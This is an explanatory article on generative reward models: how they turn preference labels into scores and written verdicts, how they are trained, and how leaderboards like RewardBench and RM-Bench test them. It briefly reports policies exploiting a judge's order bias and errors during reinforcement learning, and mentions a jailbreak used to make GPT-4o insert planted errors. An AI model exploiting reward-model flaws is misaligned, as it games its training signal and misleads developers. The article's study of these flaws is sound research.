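# Generative reward models and the leaderboards that rank them

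## What is a reward model, and what makes one generative?

A reward model scores or compares an AI system's responses to a prompt. Developers use those judgements to train the system towards responses that score well or to pick the best of several responses. Most reward models for text start out as language models, which predict text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. The usual design, called a scalar reward model, adds an output layer that turns the model's internal state into a single number. A generative reward model, or GenRM, has no such layer and writes its judgement as ordinary text, such as a letter or a grade, often after some written reasoning.

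Some tasks need no reward model. If a maths problem has a known answer, a short program can compare the model's answer with it and return 1 or 0. Research on program-checked rewards has mostly covered maths word problems, code and logic puzzles, as *Crossing the Reward Bridge* (2025) observes, because those tasks have clear reference answers. Nobody can write a similar program to check whether a summary is good or a reply to a complaint is tactful.

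*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) describes training agents in simulated robotics and video games with a reward learned from people. A reward for a task like scrambling an egg is hard to write down, and a rough approximation often produces behaviour that satisfies the formula but not the person who wrote it. Contractors instead watched pairs of clips, each one to two seconds long, and picked the better one. The team used comparisons because people found them easier to give than numerical scores in some domains, and they were just as useful for learning. Training takes hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, too much for people to judge, so a model trained on their choices supplied the reward. People gave feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions, and about an hour of feedback was enough to teach a simulated robot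 a backflip.

The procedure is almost the same for language models. An annotator sees a prompt with two responses and marks the better one as chosen and the other as rejected. The prompt, the two responses and their labels make up a preference pair.

### From preference pairs to a score

A preference pair contains no numbers, only an order. To get from one to the other, researchers borrow a statistical model of paired comparisons that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It assumes that each response has a hidden score r, and that the probability of a person preferring A to B depends on the gap between the scores:

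P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))] = σ(r(A) − r(B))

Here σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)) is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Christiano and colleagues compare this approach to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' points is used to estimate who will win.

*Generative Reward Models* (Mahan, Phung and colleagues, 2024) includes an example in which the prompt is a request to name two animal species that live in the ocean. Response A is "Dolphin and shark." Response B names sharks, whales and dolphins, which is one too many. Suppose a scalar reward model gives A a score of 2.0 and B a score of 1.0 (illustrative numbers). The difference is 1.0, and σ(1.0) is 0.73, so the model predicts a 73% chance that a person prefers A.

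Training compares that prediction with the human label through a loss, a number that is small when the prediction was good:

loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

The loss is −log 0.73, or about 0.31, if the annotator chose A, and −log 0.27, or about 1.31, if the annotator chose B. Equal scores would give a loss of 0.69 either way. Training adjusts the model's weights to reduce the average loss over the whole dataset, and confident mistakes have the largest effect on the weights.

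The formula uses only the difference between the two scores. Scores of 102 and 101 would give the same 73%, so a score of 2.0 means nothing by itself, which is why Christiano and colleagues rescaled their rewards to a mean of zero. People sometimes make mistakes even when one option is far better. The formula gives such mistakes almost no probability, so the team also assumed a 10% chance that a person had answered at random.

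### The same judgement, written as text

A generative reward model takes the ocean question and both responses as one prompt, with an instruction to choose between the responses. In their template, Mahan and colleagues instruct the model to consider helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail, and not to favour a response for its length or position. The model gives its verdict as the letter A or B, which it generates as the next token.

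We can still get a score, because a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. We take the probabilities of "A" and "B" and rescale them so that they sum to one. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2023) did this with the tokens "1" and "2". It kept the probabilities because they carry more information than the verdict alone, which would be the same at 0.51 and 0.99.

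The order of the responses affects a judge's scores. Lee and colleagues found this bias to be worst in smaller models. They ran every pair twice, reversing the order the second time, and averaged the scores. If a judge gives "Dolphin and shark" 0.80 when it comes first and 0.60 when it comes second, the final score is 0.70. Subtracting a fixed amount from the first response's score would not work, because the direction of the bias varies between judges. *Writing-Zero* (2025) reports that Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured the first response 60% of the time, while the paper's own GenRM, after its initial fine-tuning, favoured the second.

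Plain averaging is an approximation. The *AnyJev Technical Report* (2026) derives a correction that averages the logarithms of the probabilities and then rescales the result. The correction is exact if each position adds a fixed amount to a response's logit (its raw score before the model converts scores into probabilities), though real order bias may not work this way. The correction makes little difference for the ocean pair, giving 0.71 instead of 0.70. It matters more for a judge that gives 0.99 in one order and 0.50 in the other, where plain averaging gives about 0.75 and the correction gives 0.91.

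The judge can also write a rationale before its verdict. Lee and colleagues first prompted for an explanation, then appended it to the prompt before reading the probabilities. Mahan and colleagues tested the effect of a rationale on UltraFeedback, a collection of preference pairs, using a Llama model with 8 billion parameters and no training as a judge. Its verdicts matched the labels 52.25% of the time without a rationale, barely better than chance, and 67.75% with one. The second figure also pools 32 sampled judgements per pair, so the gain is not due to the rationale alone.

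However, writing a rationale first makes the score less fine-grained. The reasoning largely determines the verdict, so the token probability jumps to nearly 0 or nearly 1. *RRC* (2026) documents this in a GenRM that graded single responses, whose scores could barely separate responses of similar quality after it wrote a rationale. Sampling many rationales restores some gradation. *Generative Verifiers* (Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues, 2024) averaged the verdict probability over 32 of them. If 24 rationales end firmly in "A" and 8 in "B", the score is about 0.75, but the judge has to write 32 passages, whereas a scalar model needs one pass over each response.

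Whether a reward model is generative depends on the form of its verdict, so written reasoning alone does not make it generative. *Learning Latent Reasoning Traces for Scalar Reward Models End-to-End* (2026), for example, describes a hybrid in which one model writes the reasoning and a second takes it as input and returns numbers through a scalar output layer.

### One response, two, or a whole list

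The ocean example is pairwise judging, whereas pointwise judging scores one response at a time. For maths and other problems with right answers, Zhang and colleagues added the question "Is the answer correct (Yes/No)?" after each solution and used the model's probability of "Yes" as the score. For open-ended tasks, Lee and colleagues had a model rate a response from 1 to 10, then averaged the possible ratings, weighting each by its probability. Probabilities of 0.5 for 7, 0.3 for 8 and 0.2 for 9 give a score of 7.7.

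The weighting helps because unweighted grades are coarse. In *RewardBench 2*, a benchmark for reward models (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), general language models rated four responses separately on the same scale. The models tended to give several of the four the same grade, so the team had to award partial credit, such as half a point when the right response tied with one other for the top grade.

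Comparing two responses directly avoids the ties but takes many more judgements. Sixteen responses need only 16 pointwise judgements, but they make 120 pairs, or 240 judgements if each pair is judged in both orders. The verdicts may also be circular, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A, so turning them into a ranking requires a rule. *Small Reward Models via Backward Inference* (2026) mentions voting and tournaments. A survey, *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), recommends pointwise models where each response needs its own score and pairwise models where relative quality matters more.

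Listwise judging puts all the candidates into one prompt and returns a ranking or the top few. Picking a single winner is a special case, as *EvoRS* (2026) notes. Listwise judging takes little compute, but the rankings can be unstable. In *RMGAP* (2026), a test of how well reward models handle diverse preferences, a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters ranked whole lists and got 69.77% of the pairs right, close to the best scalar model's 69.97%. But it scored 16.34% on the benchmark's measure of ranking consistency, while the scalar model, which has 8 billion parameters, scored 57.95%.

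### Trained judges and off-the-shelf judges

The term "generative" is used both for a language model trained to judge, usually on preference pairs, and for an off-the-shelf judge, which is a general model given only a judging prompt. *RightDiff* (2026) treats these as separate families, alongside scalar reward models. Leaderboards often don't make this distinction. For example, Malik and colleagues use "generative models" for off-the-shelf systems such as Claude Opus 4 and GPT-4.1.

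Training on preference data can change a judge's verdict. Before this training, the Llama model in the ocean example praised B for its extra detail and picked it. Afterward, it wrote that the question called for two species and picked A. Mahan and colleagues selected that case to make a point, but training also raised the model's average score on UltraFeedback from 67.75% to 73.9%. A trained GenRM has learned from a set of preference labels, whoever supplied them, while an off-the-shelf judge has learned from none collected for judging, although its makers may well have used human preferences to turn it into a good assistant.

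### Putting the judgements to use

Best-of-N sampling is the simpler use. A language model writes N responses to the same prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user sees only the one with the highest score. The language model needs no further training, but each use takes extra computation. Zhang and colleagues used a trained GenRM to pick among solutions by Gemini 1.0 Pro, which raised the share of problems solved in GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths questions, from 73% to 93.4%. The result can be no better than the best of the N responses, so a reward model can't help if all of them are wrong.

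Reinforcement learning changes the writing model itself, which is called the policy. The policy writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm such as proximal policy optimization (PPO) adjusts the policy's weights over many rounds to make high-scoring responses more likely. When the reward model is trained on human preferences, this is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The usual objective is the average reward minus a penalty of β times the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far the policy has drifted from its starting point. The penalty is there because the policy will find and exploit the reward model's mistakes. *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (2024) reports that training easily exploited the order bias left in a pairwise judge until the researchers scored every pair in both orders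 and took the difference. A pairwise verdict must also be converted into a reward. Mahan and colleagues compare each response with a fixed reference response and use log(p / (1 − p)) as the reward, where p is the probability that the response beats the reference. A p of 0.73 gives 1.0, the same as the gap in the scalar example, and a p of 0.70 gives 0.85.

### Where human labels enter

Training a reward model with the Bradley-Terry loss requires a chosen and a rejected response for every prompt, as do the common ways of training a GenRM. The labels don't have to come from humans. GPT-4o labelled the 270,000 pairs in one of the two datasets that Malik and colleagues used to train their own scalar models.

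People also write the criteria in the judging prompt, deciding which qualities make a response good for each task. Lee and colleagues tried a bare request for the better response and detailed instructions like those given to human annotators, and the detailed version helped only on certain tasks. Writing criteria requires knowledge of the task, even though they are not strictly labels, and a judge without preference training relies on them heavily.

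Any benchmark that claims to measure a judge also needs an answer key. For *RewardBench 2*, people checked all of the maths items and about half of the safety items by hand. Programs checked whether responses obeyed precise instructions, such as avoiding a certain letter. For factual accuracy, two language models supplied the key, and *RewardBench 2* dropped the roughly 30% of items on which the models disagreed. A judge's score there partly measures its agreement with other models.

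Finally, researchers use human preferences to check a judge on a new task. Before relying on an off-the-shelf judge for summaries and for helpful and harmless dialogue, Lee and colleagues measured how often its verdicts matched human preferences on 3,000 to 4,000 pairs per task. For summaries, they kept only pairs on which the human annotators had been highly confident. This made the comparison cleaner but left out the close calls, where a judge is most likely to be wrong.

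## How is a generative reward model trained?

Every training method starts with a language model that can already judge responses to some extent when prompted, plus a set of labelled responses. A label marks the better response in a pair, or marks a solution as correct, and almost never comes with an explanation. The labels make it easy to train the judge's verdicts, but the rationales have to come from the judge itself, a stronger model or, occasionally, a person. The methods differ mainly in how they obtain rationales and what they do with the bad ones.

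### Verdicts alone, then reasoning

The simplest method trains the judge to answer without writing a rationale first. Mahan and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B Instruct a prompt with two responses and trained it to write the letter of the preferred response next. The loss is −log p, where p is the probability the model gives that letter. If p is 0.73, the loss is 0.31, the same as the scalar model's in the ocean example. Unlike the scalar model's preferences, though, the judge's don't have to be consistent with a single score for each response.

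The training data were UltraFeedback's 61,000 pairs, whose labels come from AI feedback. On held-out pairs, the verdict-only judge agreed with 73 to 74% of the labels, about the same as a scalar model with the same training.

To train a judge that reasons, the team used a method called the Self-Taught Reasoner (STaR). The judge writes a rationale and a verdict for each pair. The team keeps the judgements whose verdict matches the label, fine-tunes the judge on them and repeats the process, so nobody has to write or grade a rationale. The resulting model, STaR-SFT (for supervised fine-tuning), scored 67.4% on the held-out pairs, no better than before training. It was trained on the kind of judgements it already wrote, and it learned nothing from its mistakes because they were discarded.

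STaR-DPO uses the mistakes as well. For each pair of responses, it takes one judgement that reached the right verdict and one that reached the wrong verdict, then applies direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on preference pairs without a separate reward model:

loss = −log σ(β × [log(π(right) / π₀(right)) − log(π(wrong) / π₀(wrong))])

Here π(right) is the probability that the judge now gives to the whole correct judgement, including the rationale, and π₀(right) is the probability before training. The constant β controls how close training keeps the judge to its starting point. The loss falls as the right judgement becomes more likely than it was and the wrong one less likely. This is the Bradley-Terry loss again, applied to two judgements of a pair instead of two responses to a prompt. Training with this loss brought the judge to 73.9%, level with the scalar model.

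The training recipes gave different results on unfamiliar data. On RewardBench, a set of preference pairs covering chat, reasoning and safety, STaR-DPO scored 81.9%, the verdict-only judge 78.9% and the untrained judge, which reasoned before its verdict, 77.8%. The differences were much larger after training on UltraInteract, a dataset of maths, code and logic problems. Scalar models matched about 94% of the held-out UltraInteract labels and STaR-DPO only 90.2%. But on RewardBench's reasoning pairs, the Bradley-Terry model did worse than chance, the verdict-only judge scored 70.8%, the untrained judge 76.6% and STaR-DPO 87.2%. Fine-tuning on verdicts alone had made the judge worse at unfamiliar reasoning problems. A generative format evidently doesn't prevent a model from learning a dataset's quirks, though training it to reason gave some protection here. On RewardBench's other pairs, STaR-DPO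 did slightly worse than the untrained judge, scoring 75.0% against 78.0%.

Mahan and colleagues found that the Llama judge was more accurate when it wrote some of its own training rationales than when GPT-4, a far stronger model, wrote them all. With GPT-4's rationales alone, its accuracy was 62.6% on UltraFeedback and 70.5% on RewardBench. When GPT-4 supplied only the first round and the judge wrote the rationales for later rounds, accuracy rose to 71.7% and 78.3%. The researchers hypothesize that a judge can imitate another model's rationales on familiar data but writes something different on a new task, where its training no longer helps.

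### Checking a solution

Maths problems allow a simpler label, because a solution is either correct or incorrect. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned their verifiers to answer "Yes" after a correct solution and "No" after an incorrect one, using equal numbers of each. They use the probability of "Yes" as the score. They also mixed in training on writing correct solutions, since a model that can solve a problem may be better at checking someone else's attempt.

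Rationales were harder to obtain. With only two possible verdicts, a model that guesses is right half the time, so keeping every rationale with the right verdict lets through many poor ones. STaR's filter has the same weakness, since a pairwise verdict is also a choice between two letters. Zhang and colleagues therefore gave the model that wrote the training rationales a reference solution, which made errors easier to find. They removed the reference when training the verifier, because the verifier would not have one in use.

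In one example, a man cancels a $60 cable package and subscribes to Netflix for $10 a month, plus Hulu and Disney Plus, which cost $10 each with 20% off for the bundle. The solution being scored treats $10 as the price of both bundled services together, so it prices the bundle at $8 and his savings at $42. The bundle actually costs $16, so he saves $34. A scalar verifier gave the wrong solution a score of 0.999. The generative verifier worked through the steps, identified the error and gave it 0.0015.

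A verifier trained only on grade-school maths also helped with harder problems. When it selected among sampled solutions to MATH, a set of competition problems, the share solved rose from 28% to 44.6%. This training requires problems with known answers, which supply the labels without extra annotation.

### Reinforcement learning on verdicts

In the recipes so far, the judge learns from a stored collection of rationales. Many recipes from 2025 onwards have it write new judgements throughout training and reward it when the verdict is right. The judge takes the place of the policy, and the preference label supplies the reward. The usual algorithm is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek used to train its R1 reasoning model. Hong, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Think-RM*, applied it to a judge with groups of eight. For the ocean question, where the label favours A ("Dolphin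 and shark"), one round might go as follows:

1. The judge writes eight separate judgements of the same pair. Six end in A and two in B.
2. A program compares each verdict with the label. The six that chose A receive a reward of 1 and the two that chose B receive 0.
3. The algorithm computes the group's mean, 0.75, and its standard deviation, 0.46. It subtracts the mean from each reward and divides by the standard deviation. The result, called the advantage, is +0.54 for each correct judgement and −1.62 for each wrong one.
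4. The algorithm adjusts the judge's weights so that judgements with a positive advantage become more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. It caps the incentive to change any judgement's probability in one update, and a Kullback-Leibler penalty keeps the judge near its starting version.

On a harder pair, with two right verdicts and six wrong ones, the advantages would be +1.62 and −0.54. A correct judgement is reinforced three times as strongly when it is rare. Some recipes use rewards of +1 and −1 instead of 1 and 0, but the advantages are the same after normalising.

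If all eight verdicts are right, or all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the judge learns nothing from the pair. *ReasonGRM* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2025) skips the update for such groups. The useful training pairs are therefore those on which the judge is sometimes right and sometimes wrong, and this set will change as the judge improves.

The procedure also treats every label as correct. If an annotator mislabels a pair and seven of the eight judgements are correct, the one that matches the wrong label gets an advantage of +2.47, larger than any in the examples above. Because the reward depends only on the final letter, a poor rationale that ends in the right letter gets the same reward as a good one.

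### Where the reasoning comes from

Reinforcement learning can only reward judgements that the judge already sometimes writes. In *RM-R1*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) found that reinforcement learning alone did not bring out the full reasoning ability of an ordinary chat model, so they added a distillation stage before it. They gave a stronger model, such as OpenAI's o3 or Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the label and had it explain why the preferred response was better. They trained the judge to reproduce about 8,700 of these explanations, then trained it with GRPO on a larger collection of general, code and maths preferences.

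RM-R1's prompt also specifies what the judge should reason about. The judge first classifies the task as chat or reasoning. For chat, it writes a set of weighted criteria suited to the question, justifies them and compares the responses against them. For reasoning tasks, it solves the problem itself and checks both responses against its own solution. The best version, with 32 billion parameters, averaged 81.5% across three benchmarks, compared with 77.7% for GPT-4o as an off-the-shelf judge. It scored 91.8% on the maths pairs of RM-Bench, which tests whether judges can detect subtle differences in content. The previous best was 73%.

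Those figures reflect the starting model as well as the judge training. The version of RM-R1 that achieved them started from a reasoning model already trained on 800,000 of DeepSeek's examples, so it skipped distillation. A version of the same size that started from an ordinary chat model scored 79.1% on RM-Bench overall, compared with 83.9% for the version that started from the reasoning model. *ReasonGRM* shows the starting model's contribution more clearly. Its base, the reasoning model QwQ-32B, scored 90.4% on RewardBench before any training as a judge. A first round of GRPO raised that to 92.0%. Two more stages, one of fine-tuning on rationales that the model had written with high confidence and one of GRPO on hard cases, raised it to only 92.3%. On RewardBench's difficult chat pairs, the last stage lowered accuracy from 86.2% to 83.6%.

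Hong and colleagues started from a weaker model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, and tried to train it to reason at length. They used QwQ-32B to generate ten judgements for each pair in HelpSteer2-Preference, a dataset of human preferences. For each pair, they kept the longest judgement with the correct verdict because they expected longer traces to contain more reconsideration and checking. Keeping the shortest instead gave lower accuracy on every benchmark they tried. They fine-tuned the model on the resulting 6,000 examples, then trained it further with GRPO.

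On RM-Bench, fine-tuning alone gave 75.2% accuracy, with judgements averaging about 3,200 tokens. After GRPO, accuracy was almost the same at 75.1%, but the average length had fallen to 1,800 tokens, even though the reward contained no penalty for length. On RewardBench, GRPO shortened the judgements and raised accuracy from 85.4% to 86.4%.

HelpSteer2-Preference is unusual because it includes its annotators' written justifications, so Hong and colleagues could compare human and model reasoning as training data for judges. All the judges relied on people for the preference labels. A judge fine-tuned on the human justifications scored 81.0% on held-out pairs from the same dataset, and one fine-tuned on short rationales by QwQ-32B scored 76.1%. Both scored 72.0% on a related but harder dataset, so the human justifications had an advantage over the short rationales only on the dataset they came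 from. Think-RM, which used longer model-written reasoning, matched the human-justification judge on the first dataset with 81.5% and scored 73.3% on the harder one.

### Principles, scores and votes

*Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (Liu, Wang et al., 2025) describes DeepSeek's own judge, DeepSeek-GRM, which takes a different approach to open-ended questions. The judge reads a query with any number of responses and writes principles, which are criteria for that query. It then critiques the responses against the principles and gives each response a score from 1 to 10.

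A preliminary experiment showed that how much principles help depends on their quality. GPT-4o scored 76.1% on RewardBench's difficult chat pairs with no principles, 75.9% with principles it wrote itself, and 77.8% with only the principles that had led to correct verdicts. Gemma 2, an open model from Google with 27 billion parameters, scored 59.1%, 64.0% and 68.0% under the same three conditions. A judge can't filter its principles this way in use, since that requires knowing the correct verdicts, so Liu and colleagues trained Gemma to write better principles.

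The training has two stages. In the first, the model samples several judgements for each query, and the team discards the wrong ones along with any query on which every judgement was right. For queries that the model kept getting wrong, the team could put the correct answer in the prompt, but some critiques then gave a conclusion without the analysis. The second stage is reinforcement learning with GRPO, where the reward is +1 if the best response gets the highest score and −1 otherwise. If there is only one response, its score must match the label exactly. The two stages improved average accuracy over four tests by about the same amount, from 66.1% with neither to 68.8% with only the sampled judgements and 68.7% with only reinforcement learning. Using both gave 69.9%, and training the judge without principles gave 67.5%.

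DeepSeek-GRM can also judge the same query many times and add up the scores. Suppose three judgements give response A scores of 7, 6 and 8 and response B scores of 6, 8 and 6 (illustrative numbers). A wins by 21 to 20, although B scored higher in one judgement. Each judgement may rest on different principles, so the total covers more considerations than any one of them. The total is also a finer measure, since 32 judgements give totals between 32 and 320, which makes ties rare.

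Some judgements are simply bad, and plain addition counts them equally. Liu and colleagues therefore trained a second model, which they call a meta reward model, to predict whether a judgement is correct. It keeps the better half and the system adds up only those. The averages over the four tests were:

| Judgements per query | DeepSeek-GRM, all votes | DeepSeek-GRM, filtered votes | LLM-as-a-judge baseline on the same Gemma model |
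|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67.9% | – | 67.0% |
| 8 | 70.6% | 72.0% | 67.6% |
| 32 | 71.0% | 72.8% | – |

The gain from voting looks larger in the table than it is in practice, because the single judgement in the first row was generated with random sampling, which voting needs to get varied judgements. A user who wanted only one judgement would have the judge pick its most likely token at every step, which gives 69.9%. Using 32 votes adds 1.1 points to that, and filtering adds another 1.8. Eight filtered votes beat 32 unfiltered ones, so identifying good judgements helped more than quadrupling their number. The filter is a scalar reward model, so the best version of this system combines generative and scalar reward models.

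Hong and colleagues and Liu and colleagues report results that seem to conflict but are compatible on whether a judge should use extra computation to reason at greater length. In *Think-RM*, Hong and colleagues found that taking 16 votes from a judge with short rationales raised its RM-Bench accuracy only from 67.5% to 68.6%, while one long judgement reached 75.1%. Liu and colleagues tested DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at great length, on 300 RewardBench items and found that it did worse than a smaller model that had completed only the first stage of their training. R1 was an off-the-shelf judge, whereas Think-RM had been trained to apply its long reasoning to judging. RM-Bench also contains many maths and code items, where one careful check can be enough to find the right answer and several hasty ones may repeat the same mistake.

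### The cost of reading and writing so much

A scalar model generates no text, while a Think-RM judgement on RM-Bench takes about 1,800 tokens. The 16 short judgements it outperformed took 6,300 tokens in total. The judge trained on human justifications generated only about 100 tokens per pair, but its accuracy was 67.8%, slightly below the scalar model's 68.3%.

Token use multiplies when the judge supplies rewards for training a policy. Four responses to a prompt make six pairs, so at 1,000 tokens per judgement the judge writes 6,000 tokens for each prompt, even if it judges each pair in only one order. Hong and colleagues halved their group size to four for this stage and limited their experiments to an 8-billion-parameter model because a larger judge would have been too expensive.

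A judge can save computation by reasoning at length only when it is uncertain. E-GRM, the model in *Reason Only When Needed* (Xue, Wang and colleagues, 2026), first produces five quick answers. If at least four agree, the system returns that answer. Otherwise it writes several long chains of reasoning, and a small scoring model picks the best. On MATH, 58% of the problems needed no long reasoning.

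The paper claims 62% less delay and 49% less computation than a version that always reasons, but in its own measurements the average time fell by 39%, from 3.6 to 2.2 seconds, and computation fell by 34%. Removing the shortcut from the efficient system raises computation by 49%, which may be where that figure came from. Accuracy rose from 75.2% without the shortcut to 78.4% with it, which suggests that long reasoning did some harm on easy problems.

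Agreement among quick verdicts is a less reliable signal for judging open-ended responses. If a judge favours longer responses or the one shown first, five quick verdicts will agree because they share the bias, and the system will skip the reasoning that might have corrected it.

### A production example

Shopee, a Southeast Asian e-commerce company, used a GenRM to train CompassMax-V3-Thinking, a reasoning model with hundreds of billions of parameters. *Each Prompt Matters* (Shopee LLM Team, 2025) describes a reward system in which the GenRM judges only what programs can't check. Programs run code in a test environment, check multiple-choice answers for keywords, and compare extracted product data with the expected fields. The GenRM judges open-ended answers for which a reference answer exists.

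The team objected to scalar models because noise in their scores can mislead GRPO training. GRPO compares each response's score with its group's average, so small errors matter most for responses near that average. Suppose two equally good responses score 2.01 and 1.99, and the group's average is 2.00. Training then encourages the first and discourages the second only because of noise. Shopee calls the general problem advantage flipping, because noise can give a response an advantage of the wrong sign.

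The CompassMax team followed the RM-R1 recipe to train a judge with 8 billion parameters, but let the judge declare a tie as well as choose the better response. The team added 19,000 e-commerce examples and 6,000 examples of ties to RM-R1's general preference data, trained the judge with GRPO, and then froze it. During CompassMax's own training, the judge compared each new response with a reference response. The new response received a reward of 1 if it was better or equally good, and 0 if it was worse.

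This removes the noise between near-equal responses, but it also removes real differences. A response far better than the reference gets no more reward than one that merely equals it, so once the policy reliably matches its references, whole groups of responses get identical rewards and the policy learns nothing from them. Shopee had this problem across its reward system, and about 5% of groups still had no variation in reward after it drew more responses per prompt and penalized length and repetition. *Crossing the Reward Bridge* also describes a generative verifier that checks answers against a reference, but it uses the verifier's confidence as the reward, so the reward is still somewhat graded.

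On Shopee's internal test, the judge agreed with GPT-4's verdicts 84.3% of the time, compared with 74.1% for a scalar baseline. The paper reports a gain of 9.4 points, but these figures differ by 10.2. The judge recognised 98.8% of ties, while the scalar model used for the previous CompassMax recognised 51.2%. Because GPT-4 supplied the verdicts, the agreement rate measures how well an 8-billion-parameter model can stand in for a larger judge, not how often either would agree with Shopee's customers.

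The judge added little to CompassMax's training time, even though it reasoned before giving a verdict, because writing the responses, which could run to 32,000 tokens, took up most of the time. Shopee began scoring each response as soon as it was finished instead of waiting for the whole batch. This cut the time spent on the reward stage by about 85% but raised overall training speed only from 1.16 to 1.17 times the original.

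## How do leaderboards test and rank reward models?

Most leaderboards for reward models use a fixed set of prompts, each with several responses, one of which the organisers know to be better and mark in an answer key. A reward model judges the responses, and its label accuracy is the share of prompts for which it prefers the marked response. The organisers calculate this accuracy for each domain, such as maths or safety, and rank the models by their average across domains.

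The design is popular because it is fast. Reward models are used to improve other models, so the obvious test is to train a policy with one and see how good the policy becomes. Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, call that test prohibitively expensive, since every candidate needs its own training run. By comparison, Malik and colleagues report that their benchmark takes about eight minutes for a typical reward model with 8 billion parameters. But the score measures only agreement with an answer key, so its usefulness depends on which responses the organisers chose and how they decided which was better.

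### The first leaderboard

The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) launched RewardBench in March 2024 with results for more than 30 models. Ai2's announcement, *RewardBench* (2024), calls it the first benchmark and leaderboard for reward models. Until then, developers mostly tested reward models on held-out pairs from older preference datasets. *RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) reports that accuracy on those pairs topped out at 60 to 70% because annotators disagreed so often. The team therefore looked for pairs with a definite reason to prefer one response, such as a bug or a wrong fact in the other.

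RewardBench has 2,985 pairs of chosen and rejected responses in four sections. The Chat section covers ordinary requests and often compares a strong model's response with a weak one's. In Chat Hard, many of the rejected responses are fluent answers to a slightly different question. In Safety, the correct response refuses a dangerous request or answers a harmless one that contains an alarming word. The Reasoning section pairs correct maths solutions with incorrect ones, and working code with buggy code that may differ by only a token or two.

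The overall score also includes the older preference datasets, at half weight because their labels are noisy. ArmoRM, a model with 8 billion parameters that outputs numerical scores, led the open models in the paper. It scored 96.9% on Chat, 76.8% on Chat Hard, 92.2% on Safety, 97.3% on Reasoning and 74.3% on the older datasets:

(96.9 + 76.8 + 92.2 + 97.3 + 0.5 × 74.3) / 4.5 = 89.0

High scores left little room for improvement. Of the 20 best open models, 18 already scored above 90% on Chat. By 2025, QwQ-32B could score above 90% overall without any training as a judge. Once models get nearly everything right, their ranks depend on the few remaining items, some of which will have the wrong answer marked as correct.

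Some developers may also have tuned their models to RewardBench. Malik and colleagues compared scores on RewardBench with scores on its successor, RewardBench 2. The scores correlated less closely for other developers' models than for the team's own, as one would expect if some developers had tuned for the older benchmark. Frick and colleagues found that, among the top models, those with higher RewardBench scores tended to produce worse results when used for training.

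### Removing the shortcuts

Some RewardBench items are easy because of which models wrote the responses. If GPT-4 Turbo wrote the chosen response and a model with 7 billion parameters wrote the rejected one, a judge can succeed by recognising polished prose. Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024) criticise this practice in *RM-Bench*. Their benchmark has about 1,300 prompts, and GPT-4o wrote both responses to most of them. For the chat items, they used a jailbreak (a prompt that gets round a model's training) to make GPT-4o insert factual errors into its own correct responses.

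In one example, the correct response describes Schrödinger's cat as an illustration of quantum superposition. A wrong version changes only "superposition" to "entanglement". The reward model URM-LLaMa-3-8B scored the two almost equally, giving 4.48 to the correct response and 4.47 to the wrong one. It gave a higher score, 4.66, to a third response that had the same error plus an extra clause about the paradoxes of quantum mechanics.

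RM-Bench measures this weakness by presenting every response in three styles, which are concise text, detailed plain text and detailed text with Markdown formatting. Three chosen and three rejected versions make nine comparisons per prompt:

- Easy accuracy covers the three comparisons in which the chosen response has the more elaborate style.
- Normal accuracy covers the three in which both responses have the same style.
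- Hard accuracy covers the three in which the rejected response has the more elaborate style.

A judge that ignored content and always picked the more elaborate response would score 100% on Easy, 0% on Hard and about 50% on Normal. Its average would be 50%, so the average alone can't distinguish it from a judge that guesses at random. Skywork-Reward, among the best reward models when the paper appeared, averaged 70.1% but scored only 46.6% on Hard. RM-Bench is still used, for instance in *AdaJudge* (2026). In RM-Bench's safety domain, an uncensored Llama model wrote the harmful responses and GPT-4o wrote the refusals, so a judge could still choose between them by recognizing which model wrote each one.

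*JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) also takes its answers from a single model, but the model made its errors unprompted. Tan, Zhuang and colleagues had GPT-4o answer difficult questions several times each and kept the questions that it got right only some of the time. They reasoned that a model that struggles to answer a question consistently would also struggle to tell its good answers from its bad ones. The resulting 350 pairs of right and wrong answers test knowledge (154), reasoning (98), maths (56) and coding (42). The pairs may be unfairly hard for GPT-4o to judge, since they come from questions that it in particular found difficult.

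Frick and colleagues argue that planted errors differ from the ones reward models encounter in training. An experiment by Malik and colleagues supports this claim. They built factual items with planted errors, with natural errors and with both, and reward models performed worst when all the errors were natural. RewardBench 2 nevertheless uses a mixture, because natural errors alone would have given too few items.

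### One right answer among four

RewardBench 2 has 1,865 prompts in six domains. About 70% are previously unreleased queries that people sent to AI models, drawn from the project behind WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. Malik and colleagues checked all the prompts against twenty widely used tests of language models and found no overlap. New prompts matter because developers may already have trained their models on public ones. Reusing prompts from a downstream test would also make a benchmark look better at predicting results on that test than it is.

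In every domain except Ties, each prompt comes with one correct response and three wrong ones. A reward model gets the item right only if it ranks the correct response first, so guessing gives 25%, whereas it gives 50% on pairs. The responses come from 20 models, with some written by people. The variety is there for fairness, since the team found that reward models slightly favour responses by the model they were built from. The team fixed the right answer differently in each domain:

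| Domain | Prompts | What the judge must detect | How the team fixed the right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | Factual errors | GPT-4o labelled responses as accurate or inaccurate, Claude 3.7 Sonnet picked the most accurate of the four, and the team dropped items on which they disagreed |
| Precise instruction following | 160 | Violations of an exact instruction, such as avoiding the letter "u" | A program checked each response |
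| Math | 183 | Wrong solutions | The most common answer from several strong models became the reference, and people checked every item |
| Safety | 450 | Compliance with requests that a model should refuse | GPT-4o applied written rubrics, and people checked the items |
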